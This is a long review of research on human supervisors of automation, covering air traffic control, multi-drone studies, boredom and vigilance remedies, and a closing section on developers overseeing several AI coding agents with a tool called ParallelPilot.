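Willems and Truitt's comparison was not entirely fair to the monitors, who were following somebody else's plan and could not influence it. Their instructions were deliberately vague and told them only to monitor. Willems and Truitt suggest that these controllers may have been less motivated to plan ahead, since the pilots would have carried out a controller's plan only by chance. A supervisor who knew she might have to take over at any moment would have more reason to plan.

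Willems and Truitt also cite several studies that took away controllers' flight progress strips, the slips on which they keep notes about each aircraft. The controllers interacted less with the task, but their mental performance stayed the same or improved because they had less work. Marking a strip records a decision the controller has already made, whereas choosing an altitude for an aircraft requires her to work out where the others are going. If directing helps because of the decisions it requires, giving a supervisor more buttons to press would not have the same benefit.

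### Approving a drone's plans or letting them through

Drone experiments have tested approval more often than direct control. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception for up to four simulated drones.

Operators performed best and were most aware of the situation under consent. Manual control gave them the most to do but left them less aware, perhaps because they were too busy carrying out actions to look at anything else. Under consent, the requests for approval seem to have prompted them to check the computer's proposals before the drone acted.

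This advantage is not well established. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, note that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and colleagues found no difference. They also object that both studies applied a single level of automation to the whole job. A designer could automate flying the drones, navigating and managing the mission to different extents. Even if consent beats manual control overall, it is still unclear which parts of the job should need the operator's approval and which should run without her attention.

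Cummings and Mitchell tried to avoid this problem in their four-drone experiment at MIT by varying only the help operators got with scheduling and weapons. All operators had to redirect the drones when the plan changed. Those with the table, the timeline, or the timeline with warnings and suggestions also fired the weapons themselves. Only the management-by-exception group watched instead of acting, and only for weapons.

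When few plans changed, people scored about equally well with all four displays. When many changed, people who received warnings and suggestions did worst, even though that display was designed to reduce their workload. The other three groups, including the one with the least automated display, a table of times, did not differ significantly.

The suggestions did harm by prompting operators to act on unreliable predictions. The display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested postponing a strike to spread out the work. The operator needed permission to do this. She was almost certain to get it 15 minutes ahead and had no chance at the last moment, so she had good reason to ask early. But predictions 10 or 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable than those for the next five minutes, and the display highlighted both in the same way.

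Under pressure, operators treated all the predicted conflicts as equally likely and kept asking for delays as they tried to perfect the schedule. They were giving plenty of directions, so the result suggests that more involvement is not always better.

The experiment's results for management by exception are less clear. Operators had a better understanding under it, but the difference was only marginally significant. They also let the computer destroy targets after receiving a message that those targets were cancelled, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to complacency.

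But people with the simplest display fired every weapon by hand, and they too destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups who fired by hand from a timeline. Firing by hand evidently does not guarantee that people have read the latest orders. The twelve participants destroyed only eight wrong targets in total, seven of them when many plans changed, and the differences between displays were not statistically significant. With three people per display, the result for the suggestions also needs repeating before designers rely on it.

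### Acting on what one detects

Parsons, Warm and colleagues (2007) tested a smaller change to a watcher's job. They were following up an experiment by Gunn and colleagues in which people had become worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated mission of about 32 minutes. In the follow-up, a simulated drone mission, people who detected a threat could destroy it with the mouse, and the vigilance decrement disappeared.

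Approval did not have the same effect in the later two-hour study of 131 students, whose accuracy on the harder task still declined. The two studies differ in length and in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. One difference is that destroying a threat has a visible result, while approving a correct answer changes very little.

Being able to act could help because the operator sees at once that her report mattered, and feedback also helped in Mackworth's clock test. Acting also breaks up the monotony of watching and may make her care more about what she sees. A designer needs to know which of these effects matter, because some are easier to produce than others. For example, a program could give feedback on practice signals without giving the operator any control over the drones.

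All these benefits depend on there being something to detect. A person who finds a threat every few minutes will act that often, but someone whose drones develop one fault a month will spend almost all her time watching, even if she has the power to correct faults.

### Whether the brain treats a machine's errors differently

Acting might help, possibly because people notice their own mistakes through a route that is not available when they watch a machine. In their 2017 review, Somon and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabbitt in which people chose among ten responses and corrected all their own errors without anyone pointing them out. Later researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found a brief negative wave, called the error-related negativity, that peaks about 80 milliseconds after a wrong response. By comparison, the wave that follows bad news about a result peaks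 about 250 milliseconds after the news.

According to an early theory, the brain compares the response it intended with a copy of the command it sent to the muscles. Someone watching an autopilot has sent no command, so she would have to see what the aircraft does and compare that with what it should do. A smaller wave of the same kind also follows correct responses, which the theory does not easily explain. But if something like the theory is true, people get an early warning of their own slips that they don't get of a machine's.

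Watching an error produces some of the same brain activity as making one. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of trust in automated agents, notes that earlier experiments found signals with similar scalp locations and brain sources when people saw someone or something else make an error. These signals may be weaker when a machine makes the error. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) cite their earlier finding that a later wave, the P300, was smaller when people saw a machine's error than when they saw a person's. They suggest that complacency could make people process a machine's errors less thoroughly, but people may also respond more strongly to someone who resembles them or seems to have intentions.

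Their 2022 experiment used the same obstacle-avoidance simulator as Gouraud and colleagues' autopilot study. Over two days, eighteen people judged 300 manoeuvres, 40 percent of which were wrong. Each time the aircraft chose a side, the picture froze, and a second later the participant could click "correct" or "error". The click did not affect the aircraft's path.

Somon and colleagues expected the machine's errors to produce larger waves than its correct choices, as simpler laboratory tasks had suggested, but the waves were smaller across much of the scalp. Errors did produce more theta activity, a slow rhythm that researchers associate with mental control. They also expected alpha activity, a faster rhythm that often rises as people tire, to be higher at the end of the experiment, but it was lower.

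These studies only weakly support the idea that directing helps through error signals. Everyone in the 2022 experiment only watched, so it could not show whether someone who had instructed the aircraft would respond differently. The frozen picture and frequent errors also kept participants' attention on each manoeuvre, which real supervision often fails to do.

A more basic difficulty is that the brain's fast signal responds to a person's own mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong valley. If the operator correctly sends drone 3 north and it turns south, she has not made a mistake. She can notice the problem because she expects the drone to go north, but so could a colleague who had read the plan. Directing might still give her a firmer expectation, because she had to think about the route. That would be an effect on memory and understanding, closer to Endsley and Kiris's idea of active processing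 than to the brain's response to a slip.

### Comparing the experiments

The table sets the main experiments side by side. A dash marks an outcome with no usable comparison.

| Task | Comparison | Awareness | Detection | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, 2001 | Directing aircraft or reporting conflicts | Altitude recall 17% when directing, 6% when monitoring (marginal) | Same share missed; directors almost two minutes earlier in heavy traffic | No difference | Directing better in heavy traffic |
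| Air traffic, 1999 | Directing aircraft or watching a recording | Monitors took twice as long over present questions in busy traffic | — | Higher when directing | Directing better in busy traffic |
| Up to four drones, 2002 | Manual control, consent or exception | Highest under consent | — | Higher under consent than exception with a 95%-reliable aid | Consent best; no difference in a follow-up |
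| Four drones, MIT | Firing by hand with three kinds of display, or a veto | Understanding highest with a veto (marginal); prediction no different | Eight wrong targets; no reliable difference | — | Suggestions worst when many plans changed |
| Threats to a drone, 2007 | Watching with the power to destroy detected threats | — | No decline over time | — | Acting removed the usual decline |

The air traffic experiments are the strongest evidence that directing agents works better than watching them. They tested professionals, compared the same people in both roles, and found the benefit in heavy traffic, when a late response would be most dangerous. The drone experiments do not show a consistent benefit from giving operators more to do. In one study, operators performed best when their role was to approve actions. In another, an aid that encouraged them to intervene made their performance worse.

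None of the active groups in the table delegated in Miller's sense, which means choosing how much of a plan to specify and leaving the rest to the machine. The controllers come closest, since pilots carry out their instructions. But a controller gives each aircraft a specific altitude or heading, so the benefit may not extend to an operator who only selects "search area". The RoboFlag experiments let people delegate in Miller's sense, but they compared different ways of directing robots and had no group that only watched.

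### Other explanations for the difference

Active groups sometimes receive more information as well as more control. Willems and Truitt's controllers talked to pilots and heard them read back each instruction when directing traffic, but had no contact with them when monitoring. Hearing an altitude repeated could help a controller answer a question about it later, even if she had not chosen it. So a designer might get part of the benefit of directing by letting a supervisor hear or read an agent's instructions.

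More information alone cannot explain good performance, though. In the MIT experiment, each more advanced display added to the basic information in the simpler ones, yet the display with warnings and suggestions produced the worst scores.

The air traffic experiments also favoured directing because the controllers had spent years giving instructions and had little experience of watching traffic that pilots kept apart themselves. Metzger and Parasuraman accept that experience might reduce the problem, and suggest that some military controllers are already used to less structured airspace. How controllers perform during thirty minutes in an unfamiliar role is a poor guide to how they would perform after a year in it. Years of monitoring could make them better at it, but could also weaken the skills they developed by directing.

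A third possibility is that active people do better because a higher workload keeps them alert. Willems and Truitt's results fit this explanation, since directing was more work and went with better awareness. But Metzger and Parasuraman found earlier detection with no difference in workload, although traffic may have been demanding enough in both roles to hide a difference. The benefit also appeared only in heavy traffic, when people who were only monitoring still had plenty to look at. If alertness were the main cause, directing should have helped at least as much in light traffic.

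The workload of directing traffic could become a disadvantage over a full shift. In Willems and Truitt's experiment, controllers' workload ratings rose slowly during the half hour they directed traffic and stayed level when they monitored it. This result doesn't show whether active controllers would still do better after four hours.

These experiments don't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the type of job. The professionals were directing traffic, while the evidence about suggestions and vetoes comes from people with no more than two hours' training on the drone simulator, though many had military or flying experience. Experts might have ignored the unreliable predictions, but they might also approve familiar proposals with less thought than newcomers. Testing professional drone crews in all of these roles would show whether the difference comes from the people or the jobs.

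A better experiment would also separate the effect of making a plan from the effect of knowing it. One operator could plan a search for four drones, and another could study the same plan for just as long and then supervise an identical mission. Both would see the same displays and have the same power to intervene. If the planner noticed sooner when a drone left its route, the difference could not be explained by information or later control. If both noticed equally soon, a good briefing would be enough to get the same benefit as planning.

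### Whether attention to one agent costs awareness of the others

An operator who spends three minutes drawing a route for drone 3 will know more about that drone but less about drones 1, 2 and 4, because she is not looking at them for much of that time. The benefit of directing agents might therefore disappear when one person supervises many of them, unless her instructions are brief.

The controllers' results give some reason for optimism about brief instructions. The telephone questions in each scenario were about different aircraft, so controllers could not do well by concentrating on one or two. Controllers directing busy traffic still answered questions about the present faster than those monitoring it. They also looked at each object on the radar for longer, which Willems and Truitt interpret as a sign that they were thinking more about what they saw. Each aircraft needed only short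 instructions, but controllers had to check nearby aircraft to choose an instruction safely, so awareness of one aircraft required awareness of others.

Independent drones do not have this advantage, because drone 3's route along the river may have nothing to do with what drone 1 is doing ten miles away. In the MIT experiment, some overloaded operators stopped monitoring part of their team. Cummings and Mitchell describe one who concentrated on two drones at a time. He missed three targets, and one drone strayed slightly into a dangerous area. Another tried to supervise all four and left one circling over a target for nearly five minutes before he noticed it had stopped following its plan. He missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area.

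These are only two people, but their experience suggests that deliberately neglecting some drones can be better than losing track of all of them. The second operator eventually sent two drones home, but by then he had missed much of the mission. Shillig and colleagues' helicopter pilots also lost track of drones, though less severely, when they looked for one and ended up looking at another they had recently dealt with.

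*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) concludes that the need to stay aware of events puts a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Directing the vehicles is unlikely to remove that limit, because giving one vehicle detailed instructions takes attention from the others. Setting a constraint for the whole team takes little attention, but it also gives the supervisor little information about where each vehicle will be, so she would still need another way to notice when one goes wrong.

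## Whether a supervisor with little to do can be kept engaged

A supervisor whose four drones fly well for hours has almost nothing to decide, so she gets little of the benefit that air traffic controllers got from giving orders in heavy traffic. Her employer could try to hold her attention with reminders, periods of manual work or planted faults. These measures might make her busier or more alert without helping her notice when a drone goes wrong, so each effect needs its own evidence.

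### Four quiet hours at MIT

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied this situation two years before Mkrtchyan and colleagues did so with nine students. Thirty people aged 19 to 32 each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Hart deliberately made the mission slow. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and one of the four targets became findable at the start of each hour. The software prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They sat three to a room, with snacks, internet access and anything they had brought, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

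Required work took up 1.87 percent of the mission, or about four and a half minutes. Participants were busy for 11.4 percent, or about 27 minutes, not counting time when they only watched. People who had to review plans more often had more required work, as Hart intended, but all three groups were about equally busy.

Hart's team used video to sort each person's time into three states. Participants gave the screen their full attention (directed attention) for 34 percent of the mission. For another 22 percent they watched it while doing something else, such as eating or stretching (divided attention). They ignored it for 44 percent (distracted attention), mostly to use their phones, read or do homework. Directed attention fell from the first hour to the third and then levelled off.

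*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the study, reports that people generally responded faster to the software's prompts as the hours passed, even though they were watching less. Practice may explain this. Somebody who is only half watching can also easily notice a blinking button, so quick responses to prompts are poor evidence that she would notice a problem the software had not flagged.

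### How the best performers spent their time

Hart picked out the eight people with the best combined scores for finding targets and destroying hostile ones.

| Rank | Directed | Divided | Distracted | Busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% | 7% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 13% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% | 12% |
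| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% | 9% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% | 17% |
| All 30 people | 34% | 22% | 44% | 11% |

The winner, a 19-year-old student, watched the screen for most of the four hours and hardly spoke. The man who came second, with almost the same score, spent about two hours in a political debate with a woman who was also taking part. During the debate he turned back to his mission once every 86 seconds on average. Whenever he did, she turned to a project on her laptop instead of her own mission, and she did not finish in the top eight.

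Published accounts differ on how distracted he was. Hart's table lists 37 percent, and Cummings and colleagues give almost a third. Mkrtchyan and colleagues give 45 percent, but this may be a mistake, because Hart reports that figure for directed attention.

Hart concludes that distraction doesn't have to hurt performance if the operator keeps switching back to the task. The man who came second shows that this is possible. But Hart chose the top performers after seeing the scores, and those who did badly may have switched back just as often. People with the worst scores for destroying hostile targets were also distracted more of the time, 56 percent compared with 41 percent for those with the best scores.

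Frequent glances worked partly because the mission was slow. If the second-placed man looked briefly every 86 seconds, he would have looked during a 30-second problem about one time in three. The scores measured how quickly people found and destroyed targets, not whether they would have noticed a faulty drone.

Hart also compared these results with an earlier experiment in which people used the same software for ten busy minutes. In the quiet mission, more than a third of the people destroyed every hostile target and five destroyed none, while everyone in the busy mission destroyed at least one but not all. Hart takes this as evidence against the Yerkes–Dodson law, which predicts poor performance when people have very little to do. The comparison is rough, since the quiet mission had two hostile targets in four hours and the busy one had five in ten minutes. The wide spread of scores matters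 more to an employer, because a mission with one supervisor depends on how well that person performs, not on the average.

Choosing the right people might narrow the spread, but neither study provides a reliable way to do it. In Hart's experiment, regular video gamers were worse at destroying hostile targets. Six of the top eight performers had military experience, compared with 43 percent of participants overall. Mkrtchyan and colleagues gave their nine students a questionnaire on how easily they got bored, but it didn't predict performance, and the best and worst performers had the same score.

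### Why people made extra work

Participants in Hart's experiment spent about five times as long on extra work as on required work, mostly ordering extra searches, asking for new plans and editing the details of targets. Hart thinks they had attention to spare and wanted at least a moderate amount to do. The prize gave them another reason to do extra work. They also could not know whether they had found every target, so it made sense to search an area again, and this was the only way to find targets that appeared later.

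The extra activity was associated with better results on some parts of the mission and worse results on others. According to Hart's statistical models, someone who was busy for an additional five percent of the mission (12 minutes) would score about 0.2 points better on a four-point scale for finding targets, and about 0.45 points better on a two-point scale for destroying hostile ones. But their drones would keep track of known targets for about 3 percent less of the available time. The software scheduled tracking automatically, and Hart thinks people disrupted it by repeatedly intervening. Busier people also answered questions about the state of the mission less accurately.

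These are correlations, so a conscientious person might both click more and find more. The pattern is still plausible, because finding targets depended on people choosing where to search, so more activity could help, whereas tracking worked best when they watched and left the software alone. This suggests that an operator's involvement is useful, rather than busywork, when she makes a decision that the software can't make as well or has to find out what the drones are doing. Ordering another search of an unwatched valley can meet both conditions, while asking for a new plan out of boredom may meet neither.

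### Reminding people to look

Mkrtchyan and colleagues took the idea for a remedy from the second-placed man's habit. They played chimes through participants' headphones to prompt them to look back at the mission, and varied the number of chimes in a cycle over the four hours. Each of the nine students did one session with the chimes and one without.

The chimes made no significant difference to how much people did, how they divided their attention or how well they scored. Average scores were slightly lower with the chimes. Some students found them confusing, because they were already looking at the screen and could not tell why the chimes had sounded.

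The experiment was a weak test because these students hardly needed reminding. They were distracted only 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Hart's experiment. The chimes seemed to guide the attention of the most distracted student, who scored above the average for the session with chimes and below the average for the session without them. But he scored lower with the chimes than without them, perhaps because the session with chimes was his first, so his case is weak evidence.

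The students' second session is more worrying for employers. Their directed attention fell to 58 percent, and several explained that they now knew the system and didn't need to watch it as much to feel they were doing their job. Someone who has worked a hundred shifts could feel this more strongly.

### Returning work to the operator on a schedule

A chime prompts the operator to look but gives her nothing to do. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested handing part of the work back to the operator. Their participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulator while automation monitored the engines, much as in the group's 1993 experiment on complacency. The task ran for three 30-minute sessions.

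One group took over engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned to automation. Participants in a second group did this only if they had been missing too many of the automation's failures. A third group had automation throughout. All three groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups detected significantly more.

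This study provides the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, because it measured detection of automation failures and the benefit continued after the automation resumed. Manual monitoring may have helped by reminding people what a fault looked like or showing them that faults were more common than they had thought. It may also have restored their habit of checking the gauges, which they had dropped in favour of steering and fuel.

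That last explanation makes the result harder to apply to an idle supervisor, because participants in this experiment had too many things competing for their attention and she has little to do. Handing work back might make her check more, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would stop her mind wandering in the third hour of a quiet shift. It also tracked participants for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often she would need another.

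If a supervisor needed ten minutes of manual work on each drone after every 40 minutes of automation, each drone would take a fifth of her time, and four would take 80 percent. An idle supervisor has that time, but she would be neglecting the other three drones while she flew one by hand. She might also fly it worse than the computer would. Handing work back only to people who need it would reduce these problems, but the software must first identify who is missing failures. This is easy in a laboratory, where failures are frequent, but a real mission with one failure a month would provide almost no record of whether a supervisor notices them.

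### Automation that responds to the operator

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) measured operators' attention without waiting for a failure. An icon on the operator's map moved at unpredictable moments, and she had to report each move. If she noticed too few, the software began to identify targets for her. The researchers compared this adaptive automation with manual work and with automation that was always on.

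Both adaptive and constant automation improved people's awareness and their detection of the moving icons, and reduced their workload. Adaptive automation improved detection and reduced workload more than constant automation did. Noticing a moved icon is closer to catching a fault than merely being active is, but the experimenters moved the icons, and no drone or program had failed.

The experiment also dealt with overload. In each mission of about five minutes, the ground vehicle stopped seven times for instructions, twenty radio messages arrived, and each aerial target disappeared unless the operator identified it within six seconds. The software helped by reducing the operator's work, but a bored supervisor needs more to do.

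In principle, the same method could work in reverse. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues that automation should do less when things go quiet, because too little work can be as harmful as too much. It cites Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment as part of its evidence, although better awareness in that experiment did not lead to better performance. Automation would also need useful work to hand back to the supervisor, and there may be none during a quiet search.

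### Brain and eye measures

Performance is a poor trigger for adaptive automation when the operator does very little. It also reveals a lapse too late to prevent it. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, therefore used scalp electrodes and an eye tracker. Slow brain rhythms (theta and alpha) usually become stronger as vigilance falls, while faster beta activity tends to rise with alertness. An earlier system switched automation on and off using ratios of these rhythms, calculated over the previous 40 seconds and updated every two seconds.

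Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic around an airport. The software sequenced the arriving aircraft and sent them most of their instructions, and the controllers were to step in only for conflicts or emergencies. In one scenario, the software stayed at the highest level of automation. In the other, it gave some tasks back to the controllers, such as accepting responsibility for each new aircraft by hand, when the measures suggested that vigilance was falling.

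Di Flumeri and colleagues report that vigilance fell under constant high automation and that the adaptive version counteracted this by keeping controllers more involved. They say brain, eye and performance measures supported this, as did the controllers' own ratings. The brain and eye results are weaker evidence than they seem, because doing a task by hand changes brain and eye activity whether or not the controller understands the traffic any better. The traffic was also almost free of conflicts, so controllers had few chances to show they would catch one. The study supports the claim that adaptive automation keeps people active and alert, but it is much less informative about failures.

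Unlike the chimes, it gave the controllers real work. Accepting an aircraft requires looking at it, so the controller might notice where it is going. But if she can accept each one with a click, she may learn as little as the operators Bainbridge described, who copied readings into a log without noticing what they were.

False alarms are another problem. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) used 45-minute scenarios with what seem to be the same controllers, and could tell higher from lower vigilance with up to 84 percent accuracy. Suppose a system that is 84 percent accurate in both states checks an operator once a minute for four hours, and her vigilance is low in 24 of the 240 checks. It would catch about 20 of the 24 lapses but also raise about 35 false alarms, so most of the changes in automation would come while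 she was paying attention.

An unnecessary period of manual work might do the supervisor little harm, but after every change she has to remember what the machine is currently doing. In the follow-up that Ruff and Calhoun describe, operators made errors because they had lost track of this. The equipment is also a nuisance on a long shift, although Sebastiani and colleagues found that two electrodes worked almost as well as the full set.

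### Planting faults

An employer could also insert test signals, which are fake faults that the supervisor has to find among the real ones. The moving icons in the 2009 experiment were a version of this. Test signals make faults less rare, and laboratory and simulator results give some reason to expect this to help. People who train with frequent signals detect more signals later, and feedback reduced the decline in Mackworth's clock test. In the 1993 complacency experiment, people caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied.

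In Gouraud and colleagues' autopilot experiment, participants' minds wandered about as often with an autopilot that made many errors as with one that made few. Planted faults might therefore make a supervisor check more without making her more absorbed in her work. The extra checking would still be useful, because it catches faults.

Some of the gain might come only from greater willingness to report. Planted targets might make the drone operator who grew cautious while checking photographs as willing to report as she was at the start of her shift, without helping her see any better. Her team would then find less than one extra target an hour and have to deal with about 24 more false alarms, as well as the planted targets. That could be worthwhile if a missed target is a missing child, but not if every report sends out a helicopter.

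Test signals can also show whether the supervisor is watching. Real faults in a reliable system are too rare to give her a meaningful score. If she catches 27 of 30 planted faults, her employer can be fairly confident that she would catch between 74 and 98 percent of similar ones. The software could also use the score to decide when to give her manual work, which would solve the problem of the empty record.

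However, the score applies only to faults like the planted ones. A designer can easily plant a low fuel reading, but has more trouble imitating a drone that searches the wrong valley while every reading looks normal. Planted faults also have to be safe, so the software should reveal the test as soon as she reports the fault, before she lands a healthy drone. And if nearly every fault she finds turns out to be fake, she may be slow to react to a real one.

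### Secondary tasks

The easiest remedy is to give the supervisor something else to do, and people already occupy themselves with phones and books. The man who placed second in Hart's study did very well with a debate as his secondary task. But in the two-hour drone experiment with 131 students, having several tasks didn't stop accuracy from declining, though it may have delayed the decline. The airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's study also missed more callouts when they were talking or using equipment.

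A secondary task can therefore keep a supervisor awake and still cause her to miss the failure. Much depends on how easily she can leave it. A report with a deadline or an argument with a colleague may be harder to leave than a book. A task that uses the drones' own information should do less harm. She could check the last hour's photographs for missed targets, or work out where each drone would land if it lost contact. Both tasks are useful, and the second would also prepare her to take over. A quiz about the drones would be made-up work, but she would have to look at them to answer it.

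Even useful tasks take a supervisor's eyes off the live map, much as steering and fuel management drew people away from the gauges in the 1993 experiment. That experiment lasted far less than a shift, so it can't show at what point an idle supervisor would do better with a second task.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks have direct support from Mackworth's clock test, in which half an hour's rest restored performance. Hart's results suggest roughly when a supervisor might need one, since directed attention was already falling in the second hour. Participants in Hart's experiment left the room only to use the toilet. The experimenters paused the simulation until they came back, but on a real mission someone else has to take over during a break.

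Rotation takes extra staff time and can lose knowledge, since a newcomer needs time to get a feel for the situation, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. If drone supervisors changed every hour and each newcomer overlapped with her predecessor for 15 minutes, a four-hour mission would have three handovers and need 45 extra minutes of staff time, or about 19 percent more. Without the overlap, the newcomer might be rested but not know that drone 3 had been drifting east for the last ten minutes. But a newcomer might also notice a slow change that her predecessor had got used to, and explaining each drone's status would make both of them look at it.

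Sebastiani and colleagues mention caffeine, chewing gum, scents and mild electrical stimulation of the brain among the methods researchers have used to improve vigilance. These might keep a supervisor alert without taking her away from the screen, but they give her no information about her drones. The long waits between tasks would also remain, whether she used these methods, took a break or was replaced by someone rested. In Ficarella and colleagues' experiment, long waits slowed people's responses, but time on the job did not.

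## Whether the findings hold for people supervising AI software agents

Developers who supervise AI coding agents often deal with idle time by starting another agent. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft with long experience of this work, mostly researchers and research interns. The interviewees typically opened extra sessions while waiting for the first to finish, and most often ran three at once. One who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". This is the opposite of the problem the MIT students had with their four quiet drones, so findings about overload may apply to supervisors like this one better than findings about boredom.

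### How the two jobs differ

A drone supervisor can take in four positions on a map at a glance, but a coding agent's supervisor has to read text. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that one user request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, which an average adult would need more than 13 minutes to read. They also cite measurements showing that coding agents produce text roughly six to nine times faster than people read it. At that rate, a supervisor could not keep up with even one agent that wrote continuously.

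Agents also need human input more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, its coding agent. In half of its turns, the agent worked for less than about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. If four agents each worked for 45 seconds at a time and their supervisor responded instantly, one would need a response about every 11 seconds.

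A person supervising AI software agents can usually make them wait. A coding agent with an unanswered question normally stops, whereas a drone keeps flying towards a threat while its operator is busy.

| | Four drones on a quiet search | Four coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor sees | Positions and alerts on a map | Questions, summaries, logs and code |
| How often an agent needs her | A few times an hour | Often within a minute |
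| What happens while she looks away | The drones fly on | An agent with a question waits, and the others keep changing files |
| What a failure can look like | A drone in the wrong place or short of fuel | Code that runs but does something she didn't want |
| Whether she can undo it | She cannot get back lost time or a fired weapon | She can restore old files but cannot recall a sent email |

Checking an agent's code against the original request resembles laboratory tasks in which people compare fast events with a standard they have to remember. Performance on those tasks tends to decline over time, but the experimenter sets the pace. A developer can stop reading, run a test or leave the rest until the next day, so her performance may decline less.

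Long waits still occur. The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. After a wait that long, a supervisor's attention may have wandered, and she may then receive more text than she can read.

### Helping developers keep track of several agents

The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had trouble noticing when an agent needed them. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, and would return to find that a session had been stuck for some time. Cummings and Mitchell blamed the same kind of delay in their drone simulation on lost awareness. One developer could not remember what they had told the first agent by the time the second was running.

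They had found their own remedies. Most divided the work so that no two agents would change the same files, and half kept written logs of what each agent had decided. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens to show every session at once. Long and colleagues grouped these habits into five practices (planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging) and built a tool called ParallelPilot to support them.

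The tool looks for tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file, then proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. It also records and summarises each session. A dashboard shows every agent's progress, and an agent's card blinks when that agent asks a question, reports an error or has been inactive for too long. The developer can accept or change the plan, and still instructs each agent directly in its own window.

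Sixteen other developers at the company tested ParallelPilot in August 2026. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each developer worked on one small software project with ParallelPilot and another without it, for up to 20 minutes per project. Each project had six tickets, or written requests for a change. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

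| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent had finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

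Developers completed 63 percent more tickets per minute with the tool and supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment. The last two differences in the table were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the trial was too small to rule out a modest improvement in control, but any improvement was clearly smaller than the gain in noticing.

A developer can know that an agent needs help without knowing what help to give. She can see from a blinking card that an agent has stopped to ask a question, but she has to look at a busy agent's code to judge whether it is taking the wrong approach. Some participants became less inclined to look at the code. One described a tendency to "just keep going forward" and inspect less deeply, and another worried about "not thinking as hard".

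The tool may also have removed work that had been keeping them informed. Two participants said checking each session by hand made them reconstruct what the agent was doing, which helped them remember it. This fits Endsley and Kiris's account of passive processing. Air traffic controllers managed just as well without paper flight strips, but reconstructing a session may do more for a developer's awareness than the strips did for theirs, because it makes her work out what has happened.

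The trial provides less evidence about safety than about speed. Participants rated their own awareness, as in SART, and were not tested on it with questions that had right answers. Long and colleagues checked that each completed ticket matched a real change in the code, but they did not require participants to review the code systematically, and they did not measure how accurately participants could verify it. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

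It is also unclear which part of the tool helped. The planner may have sped up the work by dividing it better, and the dashboard may have contributed little. Twenty minutes is also a short time for a developer to lose track of anything, whereas Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

### How users change the way they supervise

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which is management by consent. Users can turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they see a problem, which is management by exception. Anthropic's usage study shows people moving toward management by exception as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent.

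More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor actively, but intervene when something goes wrong instead of checking every step.

Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if experienced users were no more watchful. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent proposes it, so she seldom needs to interrupt. If she turns on automatic approval, she can stop that action only by interrupting. The experienced users may also have differed from the others to begin with. The study followed accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much probably trusted it more from the start, or had more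 work that suited it.

About 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. If those shares held for experienced users, they corrected Claude or gave it missing context in roughly three of every hundred turns. The study doesn't show how many turns needed such input, so this rate doesn't establish how well they supervised.

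People also seem to supervise less closely when the work is harder. On Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, but they also give the agent more chances to make mistakes while nobody is watching.

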